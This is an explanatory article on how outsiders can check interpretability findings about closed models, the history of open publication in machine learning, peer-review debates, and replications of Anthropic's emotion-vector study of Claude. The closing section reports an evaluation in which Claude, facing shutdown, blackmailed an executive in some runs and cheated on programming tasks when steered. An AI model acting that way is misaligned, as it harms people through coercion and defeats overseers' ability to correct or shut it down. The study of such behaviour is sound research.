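# Open and restricted publication in AI interpretability and safety research

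## What an outsider needs in order to check an interpretability finding

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that explains a model's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Many researchers enter the field because they hope that examining a model's computation will reveal dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

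Much of the best-known work comes from companies that study their own models and keep those models closed, so outsiders can use them only through the company's service. Anyone can read the resulting papers, but far fewer people can repeat the experiments. Whether outsiders can check a company's finding about the inside of its own model depends on what the company releases and on exactly what it has claimed.

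### Weights, activations and directions

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, many billions of them in a large model. They stay fixed while the model is in use, and anyone with a copy can run, inspect and alter the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns an input into an output, and they differ with every input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token.

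Such a list, *h*, marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, *v*, which stays the same for every input. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a single number, *h·v*, which measures how far the activations lie along the direction. Interpretability researchers look for directions along which this number rises and falls with some recognisable concept.

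Suppose a company owns a closed model, M, and its researchers want to find a direction for faulty code. They feed M 500 pairs of short programs, each pair containing one correct program and one with a bug, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract the average activations for the correct programs from the average for the faulty ones to get *v*. When they test programs not used in the calculation, *h·v*, the dot product of a program's activations *h* with *v*, is higher for those with a bug.

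So far the company has shown that M's activations contain information about bugs, but M may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe years of work cataloguing what could be read from a network's activations, and they warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information alone.

A causal intervention goes further. The researchers change an activation and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. While M processes a correct program, they replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change. If M now answers that the program has a bug, and random directions of the same length do not have this effect, that is decent evidence that *v* helps produce the answer. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes two other common interventions. In an ablation, the researcher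 sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, to suppress its contribution. In patching, the researcher copies activations from one input into the model's run on another. All of these interventions require changing the model's internals, which a chat window does not allow.

### Kinds of access

An outsider may hold anything from the published paper alone to the whole record of a model's training.

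| Kind of access | What the outsider has | What it lets the outsider test |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Text, figures and reported numbers | Whether the argument holds together and the numbers support the conclusion |
| Code and prompts | The programs that ran the experiment and the inputs to the model | Whether the code does what the paper describes; whether the inputs contain a flaw; whether the method works on some other model |
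| Trained artefacts | Whatever the study fitted to the model's activations, such as directions or sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many features) | Little without the weights; with them, the exact objects behind the reported result |
| Black-box access | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Whether the model behaves as the paper describes, on fresh inputs too |
| White-box access | The ability to read and change activations and weights | Whether the internal structure exists, and whether changing it changes behaviour as reported |
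| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | The text the model learned from, and copies saved during training | Where the structure came from and when it formed |

The rows are not cumulative. If a company published its list of numbers for *v*, an outsider without M's weights could do almost nothing with it, because the entries refer to M's internal coordinates and fit no other model. For a small fee, black-box access lets an outsider test more than one might expect. An outsider can write new faulty programs and count how often M detects the bug. If M does no better than chance, the company has explained an ability that M lacks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, similarly defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination.

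Code matters even to readers who trust the researchers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that re-runs interpretability studies from their code. One study, written up by an AI research agent, examined how a model predicts several tokens in a row. The re-run found much the same internal components, but a correlation reported as 0.66 came out at 0.72, and the gap appeared in all three runs. The write-up had understated the correlation, but a reader without the code could not have known that the published number did not follow from it. This is a single case from an AI agent's work, so it is weak evidence of how often human researchers make the same mistake.

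An outsider needs white-box access to check the central claim of most interpretability papers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out which techniques each level of access permits. They rule out mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal mechanisms) under both black-box access and grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the inside. That is slightly too strict. Someone who could read M's activations at the right layer without changing them could at least check that *h·v* separates faulty programs from correct ones, though not the causal half of the finding. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. A company can therefore let outsiders check a finding without giving the model away.

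In practice, the person with white-box access to an AI system is usually its owner. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, treats the owner as the standard white-box investigator and an outside regulator as the standard black-box one, who needs the owner's cooperation for deeper access. Published research shows the same split. Bucknall and Trager collected 25 interpretability papers in April 2023. In 14, researchers studied models that they or their own organisation had built, in nine they used open-source models, and in two they combined several kinds of access. None relied solely on a company's query interface. The search began with the output of five AI organisations, which probably inflates the number of papers on in-house models but hardly explains why no paper relied solely on a query interface.

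Writers disagree over whether white-box access includes the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an auditor with white-box access typically does not get it. The narrower usage, weights and activations only, suits interpretability better, because the two kinds of access answer different questions. An outsider with the weights of M can establish that the direction *v* exists and what it does. Explaining why M has that direction requires knowing about its training, and guessing at the training is risky. Bucknall and Trager report that one author explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had tuned it on human feedback, then learned from several credible sources after publication that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held.

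### Four claims in one paper

A paper about the faulty-code direction could claim that the direction exists in M, that the method for finding such directions works, that language models in general have one, and that it is useful. Readers, and sometimes authors, treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next. Some of the claims are much easier for an outsider to test than others.

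The claim that a faulty-code direction exists in M is a claim about M alone. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, so changing any of these produces a different instance. Suppose an outsider follows the company's recipe on N, an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download), and finds a faulty-code direction there. This makes the company's report about M somewhat more believable, especially if N closely resembles M, but the report remains unchecked. Failing to find the direction in N would not refute the report either, since N may be smaller or may have seen less code. Only someone with white-box access to M can show that the company was wrong about M.

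Outsiders can start testing whether the method works almost at once, because averaging, subtracting and intervening require a model, but it need not be M. A critic with the 500 pairs of programs could check, without any model, whether the faulty ones are longer on average. If they are, *v* could be a direction for length. The critic could then use N to recompute the direction on pairs matched for length and see whether the effect remains. An outsider can also train a small model in which the right answer is known in advance and check whether the method finds it. Success on N and the small model would not show whether the company applied the method properly to M.

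M is neither necessary nor nearly sufficient for checking the claim about models in general. Trott compares the problem to sampling in the human sciences. A researcher studies a few models and wants to generalize to a population, but the field has not settled which population that is or what would make a sample representative. Researchers also need to decide what counts as the same thing in two models. Internal coordinates are largely arbitrary, so they shouldn't expect to find the same list of numbers in both. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond. At a minimum, they do the same job. They may also sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

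Trott then tried the idea on a simple component. Language models contain attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens when processing a later one, and some heads look mainly at the token immediately before. Trott measured this tendency in Pythia, a family of small open models, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), nine random starting points per size and 16 checkpoints per training run. The behaviour emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, almost regardless of size or starting point, and one curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly. The position of the heads varied much more.

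The result is encouraging for general claims, within limits that Trott set deliberately. The models are as similar as separate models can be and tiny by current standards, and the measure shows where a head attends but not what it contributes to the answer. The study also required 36 models with their checkpoints, all public. No outsider could have run it on a closed model, and a company could not have made the general claim from a single model of its own.

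An outsider can check only part of the claim that the finding is useful. Suppose the company proposes to monitor *h·v* while M writes code and to raise an alarm when it rises. The obvious alternative is to ask M whether the code has a bug, and an outsider can measure how well that works through the ordinary service. On N, the outsider can also build the alarm and compare the two methods directly. But only the company, or someone it gives access to, can measure how well the alarm works inside M on real customers' code and how many false alarms it produces there. The alarm could perform poorly even if the other three claims are true. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suited to the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

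### Reproduction and replication

Other sciences use two words for checking a result, reproducibility and replicability, but disagree on what each means. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study with its own data. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, adopted nearly the opposite usage.

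In interpretability, reproduction is most usefully defined as repeating a study on the same model, and replication as repeating its method on a different one. The model takes the place that data have in the academies' definition because it generates the study's data. Nobody needs to archive the model's activations, since anyone with the weights, code and prompts can regenerate them and produce new ones. This is impossible without the weights, so withholding the model from an interpretability study has much the same effect as withholding the dataset from a statistical one.

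The parallel is imperfect in one respect. If an outsider with access to M ran the experiment on 500 new pairs of programs, the academies would call that a replication because the data are new. Here it counts as reproduction because it still tests the claim about M. The distinction would hardly matter in most natural sciences, where two laboratories measuring the same physical constant each gather their own data but can study the same object. When one laboratory owns a closed model, outsiders who want to repeat the work must use another model, so they can replicate the study but not reproduce it.

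Outsiders can reproduce even part of a finding only while they have access to the model, and companies update and withdraw their models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) stress that independent replication of a test requires continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it. Once the company retires M, outsiders can no longer count how often it detects a bug.

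### Verifying a finding and building on it

An arrangement that lets outsiders use a result may prevent them from checking it, or the reverse. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists access and verification as separate capacities. It describes access as the ability to interact with AI systems, including their internals, and to obtain the relevant data, which makes outside research possible, and verification as the ability to confirm claims about a system.

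A company could have its faulty-code finding verified by giving one trusted team access to M, under contract, to run the experiment and publish a verdict. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for companies' safety and security claims. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust firms that check "their own homework", that many details should stay confidential, and that independent auditors with deep access could report conclusions for everyone else to rely on. If the auditors are competent and independent, their verdict establishes whether the finding is true. A university group that wants to know what *v* does in other programming languages, or how it formed during training, still needs M itself or a model similar enough to M.

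With a clear paper and published code, researchers can apply a method to open models and build on it for years while the claim about the original model stays unverified. Using a result and checking it are not wholly independent, though, since researchers who use a result every day tend to find its faults, including ones that no auditor thought to look for. Companies have a reason to prefer a single auditor's verdict because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes, the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

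The usual standard for openness in science comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) described four norms that scientists hold to be binding, two of which bear directly on closed models. "Communism" makes findings the common property of the scientific community, and discoverers may claim only recognition and esteem. Merton wrote that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm" and noted that the norm conflicts with treating technology as private property. Organised scepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, whoever holds them. Merton knew that practice fell short of these ideals. He doubted that scientists were unusually honest, and attributed the rarity of fraud in science to the fact that fellow experts could verify results. A company that publishes everything it has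 found inside M but withholds M itself largely satisfies the norm of sharing, but outsiders can test little of what it reports.

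## How machine learning came to publish free papers with optional peer review

Few scientists have pursued Merton's norm of common ownership as hard as machine learning researchers. Twice in under twenty years they organised against journals that charged readers, and almost every paper in the field is now free to read, often within days of its completion. Their campaigns were about access to papers, which in 2001 gave readers most of what they needed. Somebody with an ordinary computer could often rebuild a method from its description then, but nobody can rebuild Claude that way.

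### The resignations at *Machine Learning*

In 2001 the leading journal in the field was *Machine Learning*, owned by the Dutch publisher Kluwer. A subscription cost institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120. On 8 October forty members of its editorial board made their resignations public in a letter, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001), which Michael Jordan of Berkeley sent to colleagues across the field. The editors wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, a commercial publisher had served authors well by printing and distributing their work. Now that the internet existed, they argued, the interests of authors and publishers no longer matched. Authors received none of the journal's revenue and should get the widest possible readership in return for their work, but subscriptions cut them off from researchers whose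 institutions could not pay.

The editors could move to the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded the year before. Volunteers ran it, and its authors kept their copyright. The editors still supported peer review, and they promised in their letter that the new journal would keep it rigorous. According to JMLR's own history, the journal promised reviews within six weeks when it announced its launch.

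Kluwer answered eleven days later. In *Kluwer on Machine Learning* (Kluwer Academic Publishers, 2001), the company listed its commitments, including posting accepted articles free on the journal's site and encouraging authors to post their own copies. It also argued that revenue from established journals paid for new ones that might otherwise never start. A *Boston Globe* article from that November, which JMLR reprints, suggests that the company was making a concession, reporting that before the resignations authors could not put their articles even on their personal web pages.

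Some doubted that the new journal would last. Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, wished it well but told the *Globe* that it could not call itself the flagship without a track record. Shai Ben-David, who stayed on the old board, worried that without a page limit the new journal's editors would be tempted to accept too much. JMLR soon had a track record, coming first among 74 artificial intelligence journals in the citation rankings for 2002. It has run on very little money since. MIT Press dropped the printed volumes at the end of 2004 because it was losing too much on them, and in May 2013 the website filled its 20-gigabyte quota, so nobody could submit a paper until the quota went up. *Machine Learning* also survived, under Springer, and by 2018 it was making its papers free a year after publication.

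### The pledge against *Nature Machine Intelligence*

On 28 April 2018 Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of the forty, released a petition against another subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which Springer Nature planned to launch the following January. Signatories promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures less than three days later. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) put the number above 2,500 on 9 May and described unease about publishers using prestigious brands to enter new disciplines. By 15 May there were about 3,000 signatures, according to a *Science* report quoted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).

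The signatories went further than the editors of 2001 by rejecting fees for authors as well as for readers. If a journal is free to read but charges thousands to publish, poorer researchers can read it but can't afford to publish in it. Dietterich told Retraction Watch that he had in mind students and faculty whose universities could afford neither kind of fee. The publisher replied that a selective journal with professional editors costs money, and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for author-pays journals, but the petition had asked for journals that charge nobody, and the field already had one in JMLR.

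*Nature Machine Intelligence* opened on schedule and prospered. Its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was about 26 in 2021. Authors can now make their articles free to read by paying the kind of fee the petition opposed. When Springer Nature announced that option for its Nature-branded journals, Kwon reported a price of €9,500 in *For a Hefty Fee, Nature Journals Offer Open-Access Publishing*.

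Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories kept their word, but an earlier campaign gives some reason to doubt that they all did. In 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked researchers to boycott the publisher Elsevier. *No Deal* (2021), a study of German researchers who lost access to Elsevier's journals, cites a later analysis which found that 38% of those who had promised not to publish with the company had published there by 2016. Still, machine learning's main results continue to appear at conferences and on preprint servers, so the journal did not become the "outlet of record" that the petitioners feared.

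One reader commented under the Retraction Watch article that some of the academics protesting about subscriptions were on leave at Amazon or Google, where their work became company property and might leave public view altogether. This did not seem to bother them as much as a journal's fees, the reader wrote. Another commenter approvingly listed signatories who included Geoffrey Hinton and Ian Goodfellow, both then at Google, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. The first comment was unfair to researchers who had also released a great deal of software and data, as Dietterich pointed out. But it did identify a gap in the pledge, which a signatory could keep while working on a model that no outsider could ever examine.

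### Preprints, conferences and code

Preprints came to matter more than free journals. Most machine learning papers now appear first on arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg started in 1991. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they do not peer-review it. Authors then usually submit the paper to a conference, where volunteers review it. Conferences also put their papers online for free, many through a proceedings series that the Journal of Machine Learning Research began in 2007.

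The International Conference on Learning Representations, founded in 2013, also made its reviews public. Anyone can read what the referees wrote about a submission and how the authors answered, even if the conference rejected the paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, now publishes the reviews of the papers it accepts. Few traditional journals let outsiders see the objections to a paper and judge whether the authors met them.

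By the time the reviews arrive, though, the paper may be months old. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told the newsletter Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Peer review now happens after a paper is in circulation, and authors who don't need a peer-reviewed publication on their CV can skip it.

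Researchers also have reason to doubt reviewers' decisions. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. More recently, reviewers have begun to have chatbots do their reviews. ICML, another large conference, added a statement condemning the practice to its ethics page, according to Transformer.

As papers became free, machine learning researchers also began to share more of their code. JMLR opened a section for open-source software after three researchers proposed it in 2007. In 2019, NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme that encouraged researchers to submit code for accepted papers and asked every author to fill in a checklist about methods. It also ran a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on university courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and colleagues,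 who ran the programme, later reported in JMLR that the share of accepted papers with code had risen from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, even though the conference did not require code.

Every submission must now include the checklist. Under the 2025 edition, authors may still decline to release code, and reviewers may not reject a paper for that reason alone unless the code is central to its contribution. Authors who study a closed model may restrict access to it, for instance to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

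Outsiders can use an account with the developer's service to check a paper about a model's behaviour, but not one about its activations. For a paper about activations, the company would have to let outsiders experiment on the model's internals, or run their code on the model and send back the results. It could also point readers to an open-weight model, though that would test only the method.

The checklist does not specify which of these is enough. Authors describe their own arrangement, and reviewers judge it, usually without being able to try it. An arrangement with a single friendly laboratory might well pass. The rule is better than none because it makes authors explain how anyone could check their work, but it does not bind a company that publishes on its own website and never submits the paper to a conference.

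### Where interpretability papers appear

Interpretability researchers have long published outside the usual venues. In 2017, Chris Olah, Shan Carter and others launched *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal with interactive diagrams and unusually careful prose. From 2020 it carried the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in which Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, traced how the image-recognition network InceptionV1 detects curves and other patterns. The network's weights were public, and the articles linked to notebooks in which readers could run the analysis themselves, so anyone who doubted that a neuron detected curves could examine the same neuron.

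In July 2021, *Distill*'s editors announced a one-year hiatus that they said might become indefinite, and the journal has not reopened. The volunteer editors were worn out, and they had come to doubt that authors needed a journal for such articles when they could publish them on their own websites.

Olah had by then co-founded Anthropic, where he and his colleagues began publishing papers on a company website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in December 2021. The site kept *Distill*'s look and its focus on long, explanatory papers, but it has no independent editor who can reject a paper. Instead of using referees, the researchers invite outsiders to comment on some papers and publish the comments alongside them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, includes several comments, and some of the commentators had replicated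 parts of the work before it was published. Anthropic also published outside commentary with its paper on the J-space, a finding about the inside of Claude.

Published, signed comments are in some ways more useful than unpublished, anonymous reviews, and a commentator who has rerun an experiment has done more than most referees do. But the authors choose whom to ask for comments, and a commentator who thinks the paper is wrong can't block its publication. The replications of *Toy Models* were also possible because its networks are small enough for anyone to train on a laptop. When the thread moved on to Claude, commentators could no longer repeat the central experiment on the same model without Anthropic's help.

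Shorter and rougher work appears on blogs and forums. Anthropic and OpenAI run blogs for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has posted progress reports on the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, the discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish. Anthropic's interpretability team also posts regular notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This seems a sensible way to label preliminary results, though later writers who cite them do not always repeat the warning.

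### The dispute over insularity

There seems to be no reliable count of how much interpretability or safety research goes through peer review, so debates about whether enough of it is reviewed have been based mostly on anecdotes.

Transformer's article collects the critics' complaints. The newsletter's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a large funder of AI safety work, so the article hardly comes from a source hostile to the field. It describes a field that built its own system for training, funding and publishing, centred on London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where people often share offices, friends and donors. Some researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Other critics worry about bias. One group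 of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when committed investigators read too much into what the animals did. They warned that a close-knit group already convinced of the danger might over-interpret its results in the same way.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not submit to conferences. He listed their most common answers on LessWrong in 2023. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because it would be just as true of a group whose members were all making the same mistake.

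Defenders of the forums answer that commenters argue in public, within hours and often with the author, whereas reviewers discuss a paper in private. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in work on the most advanced models. Several readers who commented on the article thought its account was out of date. One wrote that most scholars in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, now publish at a main conference, and that the others work on questions academics find uninteresting. The reader gave no figures, and a critic could say that this choice of questions is the problem. Another reader doubted that academia would prove less insular in a fair comparison.

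Authors can post a preprint or a forum article today and submit it to a conference later, which weakens the argument that peer review is too slow. They still have to do the work of writing for strangers, which includes covering related work, defining terms and providing baselines. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained to Transformer why someone who expects human-level AI within two years might resent spending time on writing. But much of this work is what the critics want. When authors search for related work, they can discover that somebody published their method years ago, which forum readers who share their background are unlikely to tell them.

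The defenders have a better case on the quality of scrutiny. A good comment thread can be sharper than three hurried reviews, and nothing in the 2014 experiment suggests that a conference's approval means much on its own. But experts are drawn to posts by well-known authors and a newcomer may get no comments at all, whereas a conference at least assigns somebody to read every submission. The Alignment Forum also restricts who can join. Authors must first earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

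### Papers that readers can check

Referees and forum commenters normally judge whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion, without repeating the experiment. When the paper concerns a closed model, they cannot repeat it. Moving LessWrong posts about such models into peer-reviewed journals would not give anyone else access to the activations behind the results.

Whether others can check a result depends much more on what the researchers studied and released. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are better than chance. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions they trained while keeping an important component at or near random values. On a standard automated measure of how interpretable the features are, the best of the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones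 scored 0.90. If this result holds up, a good score on this measure is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything real in the model.

Many people in the field would like this result to be wrong, and they can test it themselves. The experiments used public text and two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each autoencoder took about twelve hours to train on a single graphics processor, and the researchers promised to release their code and the trained autoencoders. A doctoral student who suspects a mistake can rerun the comparison in a few days, regardless of what referees thought of the paper. If a company had reported the same numbers for autoencoders trained on its own closed model, the paper would still be free to download, but the student would have to take the numbers on trust.

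## Emotion vectors in Claude, published without code

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* without code. In it, Sofroniew and colleagues reported a direction in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "desperate". The directions form a pattern that resembles human ratings of the same emotions. Adding some of them to the model's activations changed its behaviour, and in a few tests made it more likely to blackmail someone or to cheat.

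The paper is free to read and includes the list of emotions and the main prompts. Anthropic did not release the stories from which it computed the directions or the code, though it did release code for its paper on the J-space. In September, Hollowell (2026) still listed both the stories and the code as missing in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Several outsiders have rebuilt the method from the text and tried it on open-weight models.

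### From stories to directions

The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of the 171 emotions but the text never names it. They asked for 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in total. They ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way into the network. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, since the opening words may not yet convey the emotion. They then computed a raw vector *u*ₑ for each emotion *e* by averaging over all its stories and subtracting the average over all emotions, much as in the faulty-code example.

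A raw vector can also pick up things that have nothing to do with emotion. To remove them, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. They kept the first *K* components, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, enough to account for half the variation in the neutral text, and took them out of every emotion vector:

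*v*ₑ = *u*ₑ − Σₖ (*u*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

The components all have length one, and after the subtraction *v*ₑ has no extent along any direction that dominates neutral text.

The researchers then ran a second principal component analysis, on the 171 cleaned vectors, and compared the result with ratings that the psychologists Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977. People had rated emotion words for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how agitated or calm it is), and 45 of those words were on Anthropic's list. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

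Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They used the phrase "functional emotions" but did not conclude that Claude feels anything. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's assessment of this kind of evidence, Williams (2026) reports that the researchers found no directions reserved for Claude's own part in a conversation, and that the same directions applied to the user and to characters in a story.

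### The geometry in open models

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried the method on two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026). Each model wrote 1,539 stories, nine per emotion, and the researchers ran both models on both sets to see whether it mattered which model wrote the stories. Hollowell stayed closer to the original, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's prompt to generate 205,200 new stories, then running them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant.

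| Model studied | Writer of the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Hollowell) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.20 |
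| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The valence result looks solid, but the ETH figures are slightly inflated because they are the best values from 31 layers of one model and 40 of the other, while Anthropic and Hollowell report a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. In Apertus-8B the choice of layer makes little difference, because the correlation is close to zero in most of the first half of the model, rises sharply around layer 20 and stays high. In Gemma-4-E4B, however, the correlation peaks before the middle and then drops sharply. At layer 28 of 42, the two-thirds point, it is 0.02 on one set of stories and 0.10 on the other. A team that followed Anthropic's choice of layer exactly would have reported that the finding failed in this model.

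Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the arrangement of the 171 vectors from layer to layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, the arrangement changed only gradually, even where the correlation collapsed. They infer that the model's later layers still contain the information about valence, although the first component no longer tracks it.

Hollowell found that some of the geometry comes from the vocabulary, which is a reason to interpret it cautiously. Before a language model does any computation, it looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token. Hollowell averaged these lists over the same stories, applied the same cleaning step, and got a valence correlation of 0.48 without running the model. Arousal reached only 0.18 in this test, so most of that dimension must come from computation in Gemma's layers.

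Language models had written all of these stories. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. They were working at the same time as Anthropic and did not set out to replicate its paper. They asked open-weight models to classify each comment, then trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to tell each pair of emotions apart. They treated the classifier's accuracy as the distance between two emotions, since emotions that are easy to separate must lie far apart, and drew a map from these distances. The map fitted human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

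This method shares few steps with Anthropic's, so a quirk in either one is unlikely to explain why their results agree. But Choi and Weber made a positive result more likely by building the map only from comments that the models had classified correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and by dropping some other models that classified too poorly.

### One gap with many explanations

The arousal results are harder to interpret. The correlation was 0.66 in Claude but never higher than 0.45 in the ETH models, and the gap has too many possible causes to single one out. Claude is a different and presumably much larger model. The ETH team used nine stories per emotion where Anthropic used 1,200, and it does not mention skipping the first 49 tokens. It also used a different set of human ratings, the NRC lexicon. Which model wrote the stories clearly matters, because the arousal correlation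 in both ETH models was more than twice as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's.

In Hollowell's experiment, the open model Gemma 2 27B reached 0.67 with a full set of Claude-written stories, which suggests that the stories explain more of the gap than anything peculiar to Claude. But Gemma 2 27B is also larger than the ETH models, so size could explain part of the gap too. The choice of ratings seems to matter little, since Hollowell got 0.64 with the NRC lexicon.

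Even so, Hollowell refused to count arousal as replicated. The result depended on running the principal component analysis on all 171 emotions before selecting the 45 with human ratings. When Hollowell analysed the 45 alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell says the original paper does not fully specify the order of these steps, so two careful teams could follow it and reach opposite conclusions.

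Hollowell had to fill other gaps too, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not state how many layers Claude has, publish their neutral dialogues, or explain how they applied the cleaning step across layers. Such choices can greatly affect the results. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test on SmolLM2-1.7B, a very small open model. A quarter of the way through the model, the vectors for different emotions pointed in almost the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Halfway through, the average was 0.36. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, complained that nobody had worked out how much of the variation between such studies comes from the models and how much from the methods. Hollowell cites Jeong's finding that implementation choices alone can reduce the agreement between studies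 to almost nothing.

If Anthropic had released its code, van der Ben and colleagues could have run it on Apertus-8B. If the arousal result was still weak, the likely cause would have been the model or the stories, rather than a mistake in rebuilding the method. The ETH team has published its own code, so Anthropic can already run the reverse test on Claude, but no one else can.

### Steering towards blackmail

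The claims about behaviour attracted the most attention, and outsiders have tested them least. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes the main experiment. Claude played an email assistant that learned from company mail that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. A moderate amount of "angry" also raised the rate, but with a large amount the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Adding "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that had no honest solution.

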